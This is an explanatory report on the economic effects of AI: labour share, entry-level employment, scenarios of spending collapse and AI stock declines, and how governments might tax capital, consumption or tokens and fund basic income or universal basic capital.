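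Workers' share of income has changed much more. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This year is likely to be the first since 1929 in which employees receive less than half. A separate official measure, which also counts some self-employment income, was at a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

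The country has not necessarily passed the substantial scenario's 56 per cent, because the model starts from a conventional 60 per cent and the official measures start lower. Most of the decline also came before modern AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, who said that the second measure stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001. Economists blame cheaper computers, imports, dominant firms and weaker unions. The recent drop is due in large part to higher corporate profits, which have reached 13.2 per cent of domestic income, up from 9 per cent before the pandemic. Some of these profits come from AI chips, and companies such as Nvidia earn them whether or not the chips replace workers.

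### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns workers at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

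A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, and they affected employment, not base pay. This fits the version of Korinek and colleagues' model in which wages adjust slowly and unemployment causes most of the harm.

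Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not conclude that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so AI probably explains some of it.

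European studies have produced mixed results. The pattern in Germany resembles that in the United States. ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) reports that employment fell for beginners in exposed occupations while total employment held steady. According to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026), full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in these occupations fell by 14 per cent, from 279,000 to 239,000, between mid-2022 and early 2026. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that firms using AI intensively had not cut total employment compared with other firms.

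Norway has excellent records and shows little effect. Facius and Iacono, in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no robust evidence that young workers in jobs exposed to AI had lost out by March 2025. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps* (2026) follows private-sector workers of all ages until February 2026. Employment grew by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that the EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate harm to young people in the European Union as a whole. The share of newly hired young people who went into jobs with heavy AI use rose from 27.7 per cent in 2019 to 30.3 per cent in 2025.

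The studies may disagree partly because they count different people. Eurofound looked mainly at people aged 15 to 29, and a problem that affects 22-year-old programmers could easily go unnoticed in such a broad group. Eurofound also classified jobs by how much people actually use AI, whereas the German study classified them by what AI could do.

If firms are hiring fewer beginners, the harm could grow later. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, warns that young people who cannot get a first job will not gain experience, so Europe could end up with both unemployment and a shortage of skilled workers.

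### Why calm figures fit opposite explanations

Korinek and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effects so far: AI may never matter much to the economy, or the change may have only just begun. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of tasks and that people used it in 10 per cent of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 per cent of all work. By their formula, this would have raised productivity by a total of 0.25 to 0.4 per cent. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because a gain that small is hard to detect in GDP figures. November's revision to a single quarter's growth changed the estimated level of GDP by about 0.2 per cent.

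All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures and differ little until after 2027, so a quiet 2026 is expected under any of them. It is evidence against forecasts that mass unemployment would have arrived by now, but almost no evidence for Acemoglu's estimate over the extreme scenario.

### Forecasts and their record

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, unusually accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group predicted substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small fall in labour force participation. Economists and AI experts predicted that if AI made extremely rapid progress by 2030, annual growth would be 3.5 per cent in 2050 and the participation rate would be 55 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent now, or roughly 10 million fewer jobs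 (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026).

These are big changes, but 3.5 per cent growth is slower than in either the substantial or the extreme scenario. Disagreement about AI's capabilities explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in the experts' answers. The rest came mostly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to an economy, so the experts will still disagree after a better model is released.

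AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

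This record is a reason to doubt distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. If the panel is making the same mistake as before, the true date could be much earlier.

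Todd's exercise offers little evidence about wages. People who predicted mass unemployment have tended to expect it too soon, as the Triple Revolution committee did in 1964. It seems reasonable to expect capable AI sooner than most forecasters do while remaining unsure how quickly job losses would follow.

### Engels' pause

Wages can lag behind output for decades, as they did in early industrial Britain. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found that between 1800 and 1840 output per worker rose by 37 per cent and the profit rate doubled, but real wages stagnated. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Pay then began to catch up, with real wages growing by 123 per cent from 1840 to 1900 while output per worker grew by 90 per cent.

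In Allen's account, new machinery made capital more valuable, but the savings to build it came mainly from the owners' profits. Capital stayed scarce and expensive until those profits had paid for enough machinery. The same mechanism lowers the average wage in Korinek and colleagues' model when investors are slow to supply capital. A pause in wage growth with this cause could be shorter today, because companies can raise money worldwide and build data centres in a year or two.

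Historians dispute how long wages stagnated. Gregory Clark's figures show faster wage growth than the ones Allen used, and England's population roughly doubled in these decades, which may also have held pay down. In the extreme scenario, output ends up 32 per cent above the no-AI path while workers' total income barely changes. That gap is about the same size as the one in Allen's figures, but it opens in less than four years instead of forty. Britain's recovery is also weak evidence that wages would recover again, because its factories still needed people to run the machines and fully automated ones would not.

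### Signs that would separate the scenarios

The amount of work people do with AI should separate the scenarios before wages do. Korinek and colleagues' growth curves imply the following path:

| Share of all US work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Mid-2029 | 3.5% | 9.3% | 23% |
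| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The share of firms that use AI is a poor substitute for this measure. It was already 18 per cent in late 2025, but most of those firms used AI for only a few tasks. How much AI does without a worker also matters. About half of conversations in Claude's chat app look like automation, which is the share assumed in the modest scenario. For software that connects to Claude directly, the figure is about three-quarters, as in the substantial scenario.

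Overall unemployment would show little at first, because the modest and substantial scenarios differ by only 0.7 points in 2030, and the American rate recently moved by 0.5 points in a year. Cognitive workers' unemployment rate, the time they take to find new jobs and their pay relative to other workers' would be more informative. By 2030, other workers' wages rise relative to cognitive workers' wages by less than 1 per cent in the modest scenario, about 6 per cent in the substantial one and about 50 per cent in the extreme one.

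Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks American employment by experience and exposure to AI. If the employment gap between more and less exposed workers spread from 22-year-olds to people in their thirties and forties, it would be much harder to attribute to a bad job market for graduates.

The model leaves out robots, so the pay of electricians, cooks and drivers needs to be tracked separately. It should rise quickly if AI is replacing only office workers. If manual pay falls while office jobs disappear, either displaced workers are moving into manual jobs faster than Korinek and colleagues expect, or machines have started to do those jobs too.

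## Whether production and spending would hold up during the change

People who lose their wages buy less. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios leave this out, so they cannot show whether firms would still have enough customers. The Triple Revolution committee and Moravec both feared that automated factories would be unable to sell what they made, and people on Wall Street began to share this fear in 2026.

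### The argument that spending would collapse

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) takes the form of a memo to investors from June 2028. It calls itself a scenario and not a prediction, but Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that it "gripped Wall Street" within days of appearing in February. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026. The economy gets there in four steps:

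1. AI improves, and firms use it to replace office workers.
2. Those workers spend less, and so do colleagues who fear they are next.
3. Firms that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut costs by buying more AI and dismissing more people.
4. Spending falls again, and the cycle repeats.

Falling sales normally make firms invest less, which might slow automation. Citrini Research thinks automation would continue anyway because firms would pay for AI out of the wages they saved. In its example, a company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million.

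In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) use a model to show that firms might keep replacing workers with machines even if they foresaw the resulting loss of sales. Suppose ten equal firms employ people at $100 a day, and a machine can do the same work for $80. A worker who loses her job finds other income of $30 a day and would have spent half of the missing $70 on the ten firms' products, so together the firms lose $35 in sales. The firm that dismissed her saves $20 and bears only $3.50 of the loss, so it gains. But if every firm dismisses one worker, each loses $35 in sales to save $20. A firm that held back alone would do even worse, losing $31.50 in sales and saving nothing.

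In this example, all ten firms end up worse off only if the machine costs more than $65 a day. At $30, they would gain as a group from some automation, but if there were very many firms, they would still automate twice as much as was best for the group. So the trap is most harmful when AI is only slightly cheaper than people, like the mediocre AI that Benjamin Jones fears. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on the firms' products, and most of the replies to Citrini Research dispute a similar assumption.

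### Where the lost wages go

*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, points out that in national accounting somebody buys everything an economy sells, so if output is rising, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must be rising too. The analyst Gerard MacDonell, quoted by Finviz, similarly argues that production creates income and that whoever receives it will probably spend it.

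This is a good answer to the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates. It doesn't rule out the recession the memo goes on to describe, because the accounts would still balance at a lower level of output. Whether that recession happens depends on what the new owners of the income do with it.

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, supposes that workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners spend 20 per cent. With those rates, 100 units of lost wages that become profit could go two ways:

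| What the 100 pays for | Workers receive it | Owners receive it, but investment doesn't rise | Owners receive it and invest what they save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Investment, such as data centres and houses | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Total spending | 100 | 30 | 100 |

If investment doesn't rise, owners try to save 80, but firms with falling sales want to borrow only 10, so goods worth 70 go unsold. If firms then dismiss the workers who earned that 70, spending drops by another 63, much as Citrini Research describes. If owners invest all their savings, total spending does not change, but money goes to chips and power plants instead of restaurant meals, and the people who lost the 100 are no better off. Competition could also force firms to pass on some of their cost savings as lower prices, leaving other customers more to spend.

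Imas also works out the effect on a whole economy when labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent. If nobody invests, output is

Y = B / (1 − m)

where B is what people buy whatever their income, and m is the share of extra income that the average recipient spends. At first B is 38 and m is 0.62, so output is 100. Automation moves income to owners, which cuts m to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise B only to 40, because people can use only so many toasters, and output falls to 52. To keep it at 100, B would have to double. Investment could fill the gap instead, but in Imas's example it would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to more than half.

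Imas nevertheless thinks a lasting decline is unlikely. He told Patel that it would require owners to want nothing more and also refuse to invest. People have kept finding new things to want, and governments would probably step in before output shrank for long. Trammell found the conditions so implausible that he called the essay "pretty dumb", and Imas replied that their implausibility was his point.

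The reply is convincing about the long run for the world as a whole, but it may not hold for a single country. India exports more than $200 billion of IT services a year, according to Citrini Research. If American firms replaced Indian programmers with AI, most of the gains would go to American owners, who might spend very little of them in India.

A slower decline could come from too little saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people's savings from their wages fund the country's capital. In one simulation, automation first raises national income by 7.8 per cent. Falling wages then reduce saving, the capital stock shrinks by 65 per cent, and income ends up 4.2 per cent below where it began. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. A collapse in spending would have the opposite cause, since it requires owners to save more than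 anyone wants to borrow. If the rich save as much as Trammell and Patel expect, a shortage of capital is less likely than a collapse in spending.

### Why a slump could still come first

According to Citadel Securities, a lasting slump would require faster adoption, machines that replace nearly all labour, almost no new investment, no government response and unlimited compute. A slump of two or three years would need much less, because debts fall due before the economy has time to adjust.

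Americans owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages, and lenders mostly assume that borrowers will keep earning roughly what they earn now. In a scenario from Citrini Research, one character's income falls from $180,000 a year at a software company to $45,000 as an Uber driver. If her mortgage costs $4,000 a month, the payments exceed her whole income, even though she was a safe borrower when she took out the loan. Business owners may eventually spend the money she used to earn, but their spending would not help her repay the loan.

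The best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, according to the memo, so job losses among them would hurt shops and restaurants badly. Their savings could hide the damage for two or three quarters. Private lenders have lent heavily to software companies, partly with life insurance customers' money, so some losses on those loans would reach savers. So far, though, AI seems to have hurt workers aged 22 to 25 the most, and few of them have mortgages.

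A recession that automation did not cause could still set off job losses from automation. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of such losses come in the first year of recessions. Firms can put off a disruptive reorganisation while they have plenty of orders, but they have to cut costs when sales fall. Several years of automation could therefore happen at once, when few other employers are hiring.

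Central banks might also react late. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that investors saw a 95 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates at its meeting on 8–9 December, even after employment fell in November. Inflation is above the Fed's target, and Andrew Hollenhorst of Citi, quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*, thinks one weak jobs report will not change its mind. He notes that in 2018 the S&P 500 fell about 20 per cent before the Fed softened its policy.

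### The fall in AI shares

The reply to Citrini Research depends on owners continuing to invest. Much of today's investment goes into AI, which investors have become less willing to fund since October 2026.

American technology shares peaked on 6 October. By 25 November the Nasdaq-100 index had briefly fallen 20 per cent below that peak, and an index of chip companies was more than 43 per cent below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). CNA attributes the fall to the cost of data centres and the debt used to finance them, rising inflation, proposed tariffs, and Democratic wins in the midterm elections, which investors expect to bring more regulation. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, yielded almost 18 per cent, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default.

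Shares fell again on 4 December. The media reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 per cent below its internal target. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 per cent after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing.

In Citrini Research's memo, shares also peak in October 2026, but for nearly the opposite reason: AI works so well that it ruins the customers of the companies that buy it. The memo has the yield on ten-year government bonds falling from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent as investors foresee weak spending. The actual yield is about 5 per cent, and investors worry that AI earns too little.

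A slump in AI investment could do considerable but not catastrophic damage. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) describes an International Monetary Fund scenario in which a slump cuts world output by 1.1 per cent and US output by 1.8 per cent by 2028. The IMF does not think this would be a global recession. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, cited in 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), estimates that spending on American data centres and related infrastructure will average 3.6 per cent of US GDP a year until 2032. Halving that spending would directly remove 1.8 per cent of GDP, although part of the loss would fall on the Asian countries that make the equipment.

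Shareholders would also feel poorer and spend less. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, judged that high share prices had so far supported spending more than AI construction had. Debt could spread the losses further. ETV Bharat's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026) reports that the largest data-centre companies' share of new investment-grade bonds has risen from under 1 per cent to 10 per cent in two years. These companies also invest in AI developers, which rent data centres from them, so if a developer failed, the same company could lose both a customer and an investment.

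The Levy Institute's *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* likens this to the run-up to the 2008 crisis. The comparison fits borrowers such as CoreWeave better than it fits Google or Microsoft, which have large cash reserves.

A slump would slow the building of new computing capacity and might delay some automation. But firms could still cut jobs by using the AI they already had, so wages and investment might fall together. Little except government support would then sustain spending.

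### Energy, materials and a few providers

Production could also falter if the economy runs short of things AI needs. In another IMF scenario, AI works as hoped but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up, so inflation and interest rates rise and growth slows for a while. Citadel Securities' *From inflation shock to demand destruction* mentions the rising cost of reliable power, damage to infrastructure and shortages of helium, which chip factories use. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports a similar IMF warning about energy, made during a war in the Middle East that has already raised energy prices. Data centres also need builders and electricians, whose work machines cannot yet do.

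Citadel Securities argues that if many firms automate at once, the price of compute will rise until some of them find people cheaper, which would help workers. How much it would help depends on how cheap AI is initially. Citrini Research imagines an AI agent that costs $200 a month and replaces a manager who earns $180,000 a year. The agent's price could rise 75-fold before the manager became the cheaper choice.

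Shortages make a slump harder to fix. A central bank can respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, but if electricity and chips are scarce, lower rates mostly raise the prices of both. Office workers could lose their pay while their bills rise.

If many firms rely on the same few AI providers, one provider's failure could stop many of them at once. Imagine 1,000 firms, each with its own staff and a 1 per cent chance of being unable to work on any given day. About ten are out of action each day, and the others can cover for them. If all 1,000 rely on one AI provider with the same 1 per cent chance of failure, nothing goes wrong on most days, but about once in 100 days they all stop together. The average loss is the same, but hospitals and payment systems would cope far worse with all the firms stopping at once. The firms could not quickly go back to human work if they had dismissed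 the people who knew how to do it. A provider might also go bankrupt in a slump, and a second provider would be a poor backup if it rented the same data centres.

### What could steady the economy

| Stabiliser | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower interest rates | Make borrowing cheaper for firms and households | Inflation may prevent cuts, and rates cannot fall far below zero |
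| Unemployment benefits | Replace part of lost pay automatically | End after about six months in most US states |
| Short-time work | The state covers part of the pay when firms cut hours instead of jobs | Preserves jobs that may never come back |
| Wage insurance | Tops up pay for people who take a worse job | Requires a job to take |
| Emergency payments | Can reach almost everyone | Politicians have to agree on them |

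The Fed's target range is 3.75 to 4 per cent, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026), so it could cut by nearly four percentage points before reaching zero. It cut by about five points in response to each of the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007. Cuts would most help indebted households and firms that still had customers, but they would not replace the former manager's lost salary.

Unemployment benefits work faster than measures that need a new vote, but governments designed them for people who would soon find similar work. Job searches are already unusually long, and many outlast the payments. Cheng and Schaal credit short-time work with making Germany the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 crisis, but orders fell only temporarily then, and the jobs were still there afterwards. Wage insurance seems better suited to automation. Cheng and Schaal report that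 an American scheme raised participants' chance of having a job by 8 to 17 per cent and largely paid for itself.

The pandemic showed that governments can send out money quickly in an emergency. Imas thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would count as an emergency. He worries more about a slow decline in which people keep moving to worse-paid jobs, because the unemployment rate might barely change and politicians would feel little pressure to act.

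Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that payments keep people spending but give no firm a reason to automate less. They favour a tax on each automated task equal to the sales other firms lose because of it, which would be $31.50 a day in the ten-firm example.

### Signs of a collapse in spending

Cheaper production normally raises profits, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs. Another sign would be borrowers with excellent credit missing mortgage payments in cities with many office jobs. Prices and long-term interest rates would probably fall as well.

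In the United States in December 2026, profits are a high share of national income, inflation is above target, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that consumer sentiment is improving. This is good evidence that the country is not short of spending now, but weak evidence about how spending would hold up during mass layoffs, because there have not been any.

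The fall in AI shares may be a better test of the reply to Citrini Research. If AI companies build less and other investment grows to make up the difference, that would show that savings can move elsewhere when their main use declines. If total investment drops and stays low even after interest rates fall, the middle column of the table will look much more plausible.

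## Whether governments could raise and share the income

A government can borrow to keep people spending through a slump, but it needs permanent revenue to support people whose wages never recover. As wages shrank, governments would have to find something else to tax. They would also have to decide whether to give people cash, services or a share of the machines.

### What would be left to tax

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the transition into two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. As labour taxes and then consumption taxes raise less revenue, governments are left with taxes on capital.

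If workers receive a share s of income, the most that a flat labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

where ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of output when workers receive 60 per cent of income, and 18 per cent when they receive 20 per cent. All American taxes together now raise about 25 per cent of GDP. Once workers' share fell below about 29 per cent, no labour tax could match that, even at a rate of 88 per cent.

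In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. A constant 25 per cent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth, because $100 from either source buys only $80 worth of goods. The consumption tax therefore reaches owners of capital without requiring officials to value their assets.

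A consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged, because it takes the same fraction whether the saver spends the money now or in 30 years. Someone who invests $100 at 10 per cent ends up with $1,745 after 30 years, but a 30 per cent tax on each year's return would cut this to $761.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent to replace all current American taxes. The United States would first have to create a national value-added tax. Every other OECD country already has one, as Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) points out.

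On its own, such a tax would be hardest on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income than the rich do. Sharing the revenue equally reverses this. If one household spends $20,000 and another $200,000, a 25 per cent tax collects $5,000 from the first and $50,000 from the second, and each gets $27,500 back.

The more serious difficulty with a consumption tax is that much of the revenue would come late. Suppose owners receive $80 of every $100 of income and spend only $16 of it. A 25 per cent consumption tax would collect $4 from them, while a 25 per cent income tax would collect $20. Owners would pay more later, when they spent their fortunes, and a government could borrow against that revenue in the meantime. But lenders would have to trust later governments to keep the tax, and Trammell and Patel worry that the rich would put off spending until a government lowered it.

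In the second stage, much of the income might never reach human consumers. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI system that owns all the capital. They compare taxing this capital to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent. The results are similar if the owners are a few people who already have all they want and reinvest the rest.

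If the capital would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax, a 10 per cent tax would pay people more than a 4 per cent tax for the first 15 years, and less in every year after that. The 4 per cent figure depends on how willing people are to wait for a richer future. If they are less willing, Korinek and Lockwood's formula gives 11 per cent with the same growth. Their model also assumes that a government could make the owner of all the capital pay.

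### Comparing the taxes

| Tax on | What it reaches | What it discourages | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Everyone's spending, whatever the source of the money | Buying things instead of making or doing them at home | Misses income that owners or machines reinvest |
| Capital income | Profits, interest and capital gains | Saving and investment | Owners can invest elsewhere |
| Compute and robots | The machines themselves | Building more machines | Owners can build elsewhere |
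| Tokens | Use of AI | Firms' use of AI, unless they are exempt | May shrink as AI software gets cheaper |
| Land and natural resources | Payments for using them | Almost nothing | About 5 per cent of income |
| Inheritances | Fortunes, once a generation | Saving for heirs | Slow |

Tokens are the units of text or other data that AI models process, and providers use them to calculate bills. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax a family's chatbot but not a hospital's diagnostic tool, because taxing what firms use makes production less efficient. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* objects that a token tax assumes the profits will go to whoever sells the computing. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, the profits might go to the owners of scarce data instead.

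Taxing land avoids most of these problems, because landowners cannot move it abroad or make less of it in response to a tax. But nobody would want to own land if the tax were higher than the rent. Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of income, so even a tax that took all of those earnings would raise only about a fifth of what American taxes raise now. In practice the tax would raise less, because the value of a field is hard to separate from the value of its irrigation. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to rise eventually, when robot factories and solar panels have filled much of the available space, but that could take a long time.

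Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same reasoning to radio spectrum, satellite orbits and monopoly profits. A tax on such profits can be very high, as in Norway, where oil companies pay 78 per cent of their profits after deducting costs and still drill. But oil companies have to drill where the oil is. It is also hard to tell whether an AI company's large profits come from a monopoly or are the reward for a risky investment that failed for most of its rivals.

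Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned for. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. The revenue could top up small inheritances, perhaps with a grant for every baby. But a 40 per cent inheritance tax collected every 30 years shrinks a fortune only as much as a yearly tax of 1.7 per cent, and if people lived longer, it would be collected less often.

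### Why one country cannot tax capital heavily alone

Owners rarely move machines between countries, but when the machines wear out, they can put the replacements in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor starts reinvesting all returns in the other. At a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country takes most of a decade to have twice as much of the capital as the high-tax one. At 100 per cent, it takes less than a year.

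A robot factory that needed no local workers could also run in an almost empty country, at sea or in space. Rich countries can punish tax havens today because most havens have small economies. A haven that attracted enough self-expanding machinery could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

An agreement on tax rates would help, but each government would be tempted to break it. Suppose ten countries each have capital income of 100 and tax it at 30 per cent, so each collects 30. If one cuts its rate to 10 per cent and attracts half of the others' capital, its revenue rises to 55, but each of the others collects only 15 and total revenue falls from 300 to 190. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help countries detect violations and commit to punishing them, though they call this hope tenuous.

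Countries can also defend themselves in some ways alone. They can tax what residents buy, since residents move less readily than capital. Anthropic describes a proposal by the tax expert David Gamage to tax companies according to where their customers are. Moving a data centre abroad would then save no tax.

These defences work better for raising revenue than for limiting inequality. Ownership of capital could become increasingly concentrated even with a consumption tax, so Trammell and Patel still want a progressive tax on capital itself. But they expect this tax to slow growth more under full automation than it would today.

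### The American budget

Faster growth alone would not enable the US government to replace wages. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) start from official projections that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent three decades later. They ask what AI would change if Congress did nothing.

In the mildest scenario, everyone's income grows in proportion, and debt as a share of GDP ends up 39 percentage points lower than projected. In the most extreme scenario, the extra productivity growth is twice as large, GDP is 35 per cent higher, and the number of workers falls by 6 per cent. All the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. Debt ends up 49 points lower than projected, at about 126 per cent of GDP, which is still higher than today.

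If the richest fifth received the same extra income partly as wages, debt would fall by 94 points. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect about 15 per cent of the extra capital income, compared with an average tax rate of 25.9 per cent on the richest fifth's income. The 15 per cent is a rough average of a low rate on new investment and a higher one on existing assets and unusually large profits, with an allowance for evasion.

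Even these improvements may be overstated. In the mildest scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than GDP. The pensions of people already retired, for example, rise with prices rather than with other people's incomes. Congress has usually let most other spending keep pace with the economy, and voters might demand more if it fell behind.

### How large a payment could be

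A universal basic income (UBI) of $15,000 a year for each American would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues. That is nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. The payment per person that a tax on capital income could fund is

GDP × capital share × tax rate ÷ population

The table applies this to a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States. The first two rows use roughly today's GDP, and the rest are hypothetical.

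| GDP | Capital share | Tax rate | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 trillion | 40% | 15% | $5,300 |
| $30 trillion | 40% | 30% | $10,600 |
| $60 trillion | 80% | 30% | $42,400 |
| $300 trillion | 95% | 30% | $251,500 |

These figures assume that the state pays out everything it collects. In the third row, the tax raises 24 per cent of GDP. If that revenue also had to pay for schools, hospitals, courts and defence, at a cost of 15 per cent of GDP, the payment would fall to $15,900.

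The table also treats all capital income as profit. This could be badly wrong, because GDP includes output that only replaces worn-out or outdated equipment and so can't be shared. In Albrecht's example of fast-ageing AI hardware, the machines earn 33 per cent of their value each year but lose 30 per cent of that value, so only one-eleventh of the income is profit. A 30 per cent tax on all the income would leave investors with a loss. If all capital were like this and the state taxed only the profit, the payment in the third row would be less than $4,000.

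A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s, looks cheaper than a UBI but can have the same result. Under a UBI of $15,000 with a 30 per cent tax on earnings, someone who earns $20,000 receives $15,000, pays $6,000 in tax and is $9,000 better off. Under a negative income tax, the state just sends that person $9,000. Less money changes hands, but officials have to know everyone's income before they can pay. Wages are fairly easy to track, but capital gains are much harder because owners can postpone them.

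### From cash to control

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines as well as the income from them.

| Design | What a citizen receives | Control over the machines |
|---|---|---|
| UBI | Cash | Voting for a government that can tax and regulate the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A dividend, or better public services | The state votes as a shareholder |
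| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Shares and their dividends | Citizens can vote as shareholders |
| UBC with shut-off rights | Shares, and a device that can stop particular machines | Citizens can stop production directly |

Universal basic services, such as free housing, food and health care, concern what people get rather than who controls the capital. They protect people better than cash does when something scarce becomes expensive. For example, a tenant with a guaranteed flat does not need a bigger payment when land prices rise, though the drawback is that the state chooses the flat.

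Public ownership of company shares has two practical advantages over a tax. A shareholder still receives dividends if the company moves abroad. And Dynan and colleagues point out that companies hide profits from the tax office to pay their owners more, so a public owner would share in the profits that escape tax.

Trammell and Ho ask why the state should buy shares for people instead of giving them cash to buy their own. One reason is that many people would save too little, having grown up in a world where they could always earn a living. Another is that widely spread ownership also protects people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone. A large public fund could also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and might be able to buy into private companies.

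UBC would fail if people could sell their shares freely. Those who needed money would sell to those who had it, and ownership would gradually become concentrated again. But if people could never sell their shares, the shares wouldn't help them in an emergency. As a compromise, Dynan and colleagues suggest letting people cash in their claims only at a certain age or after specified life events.

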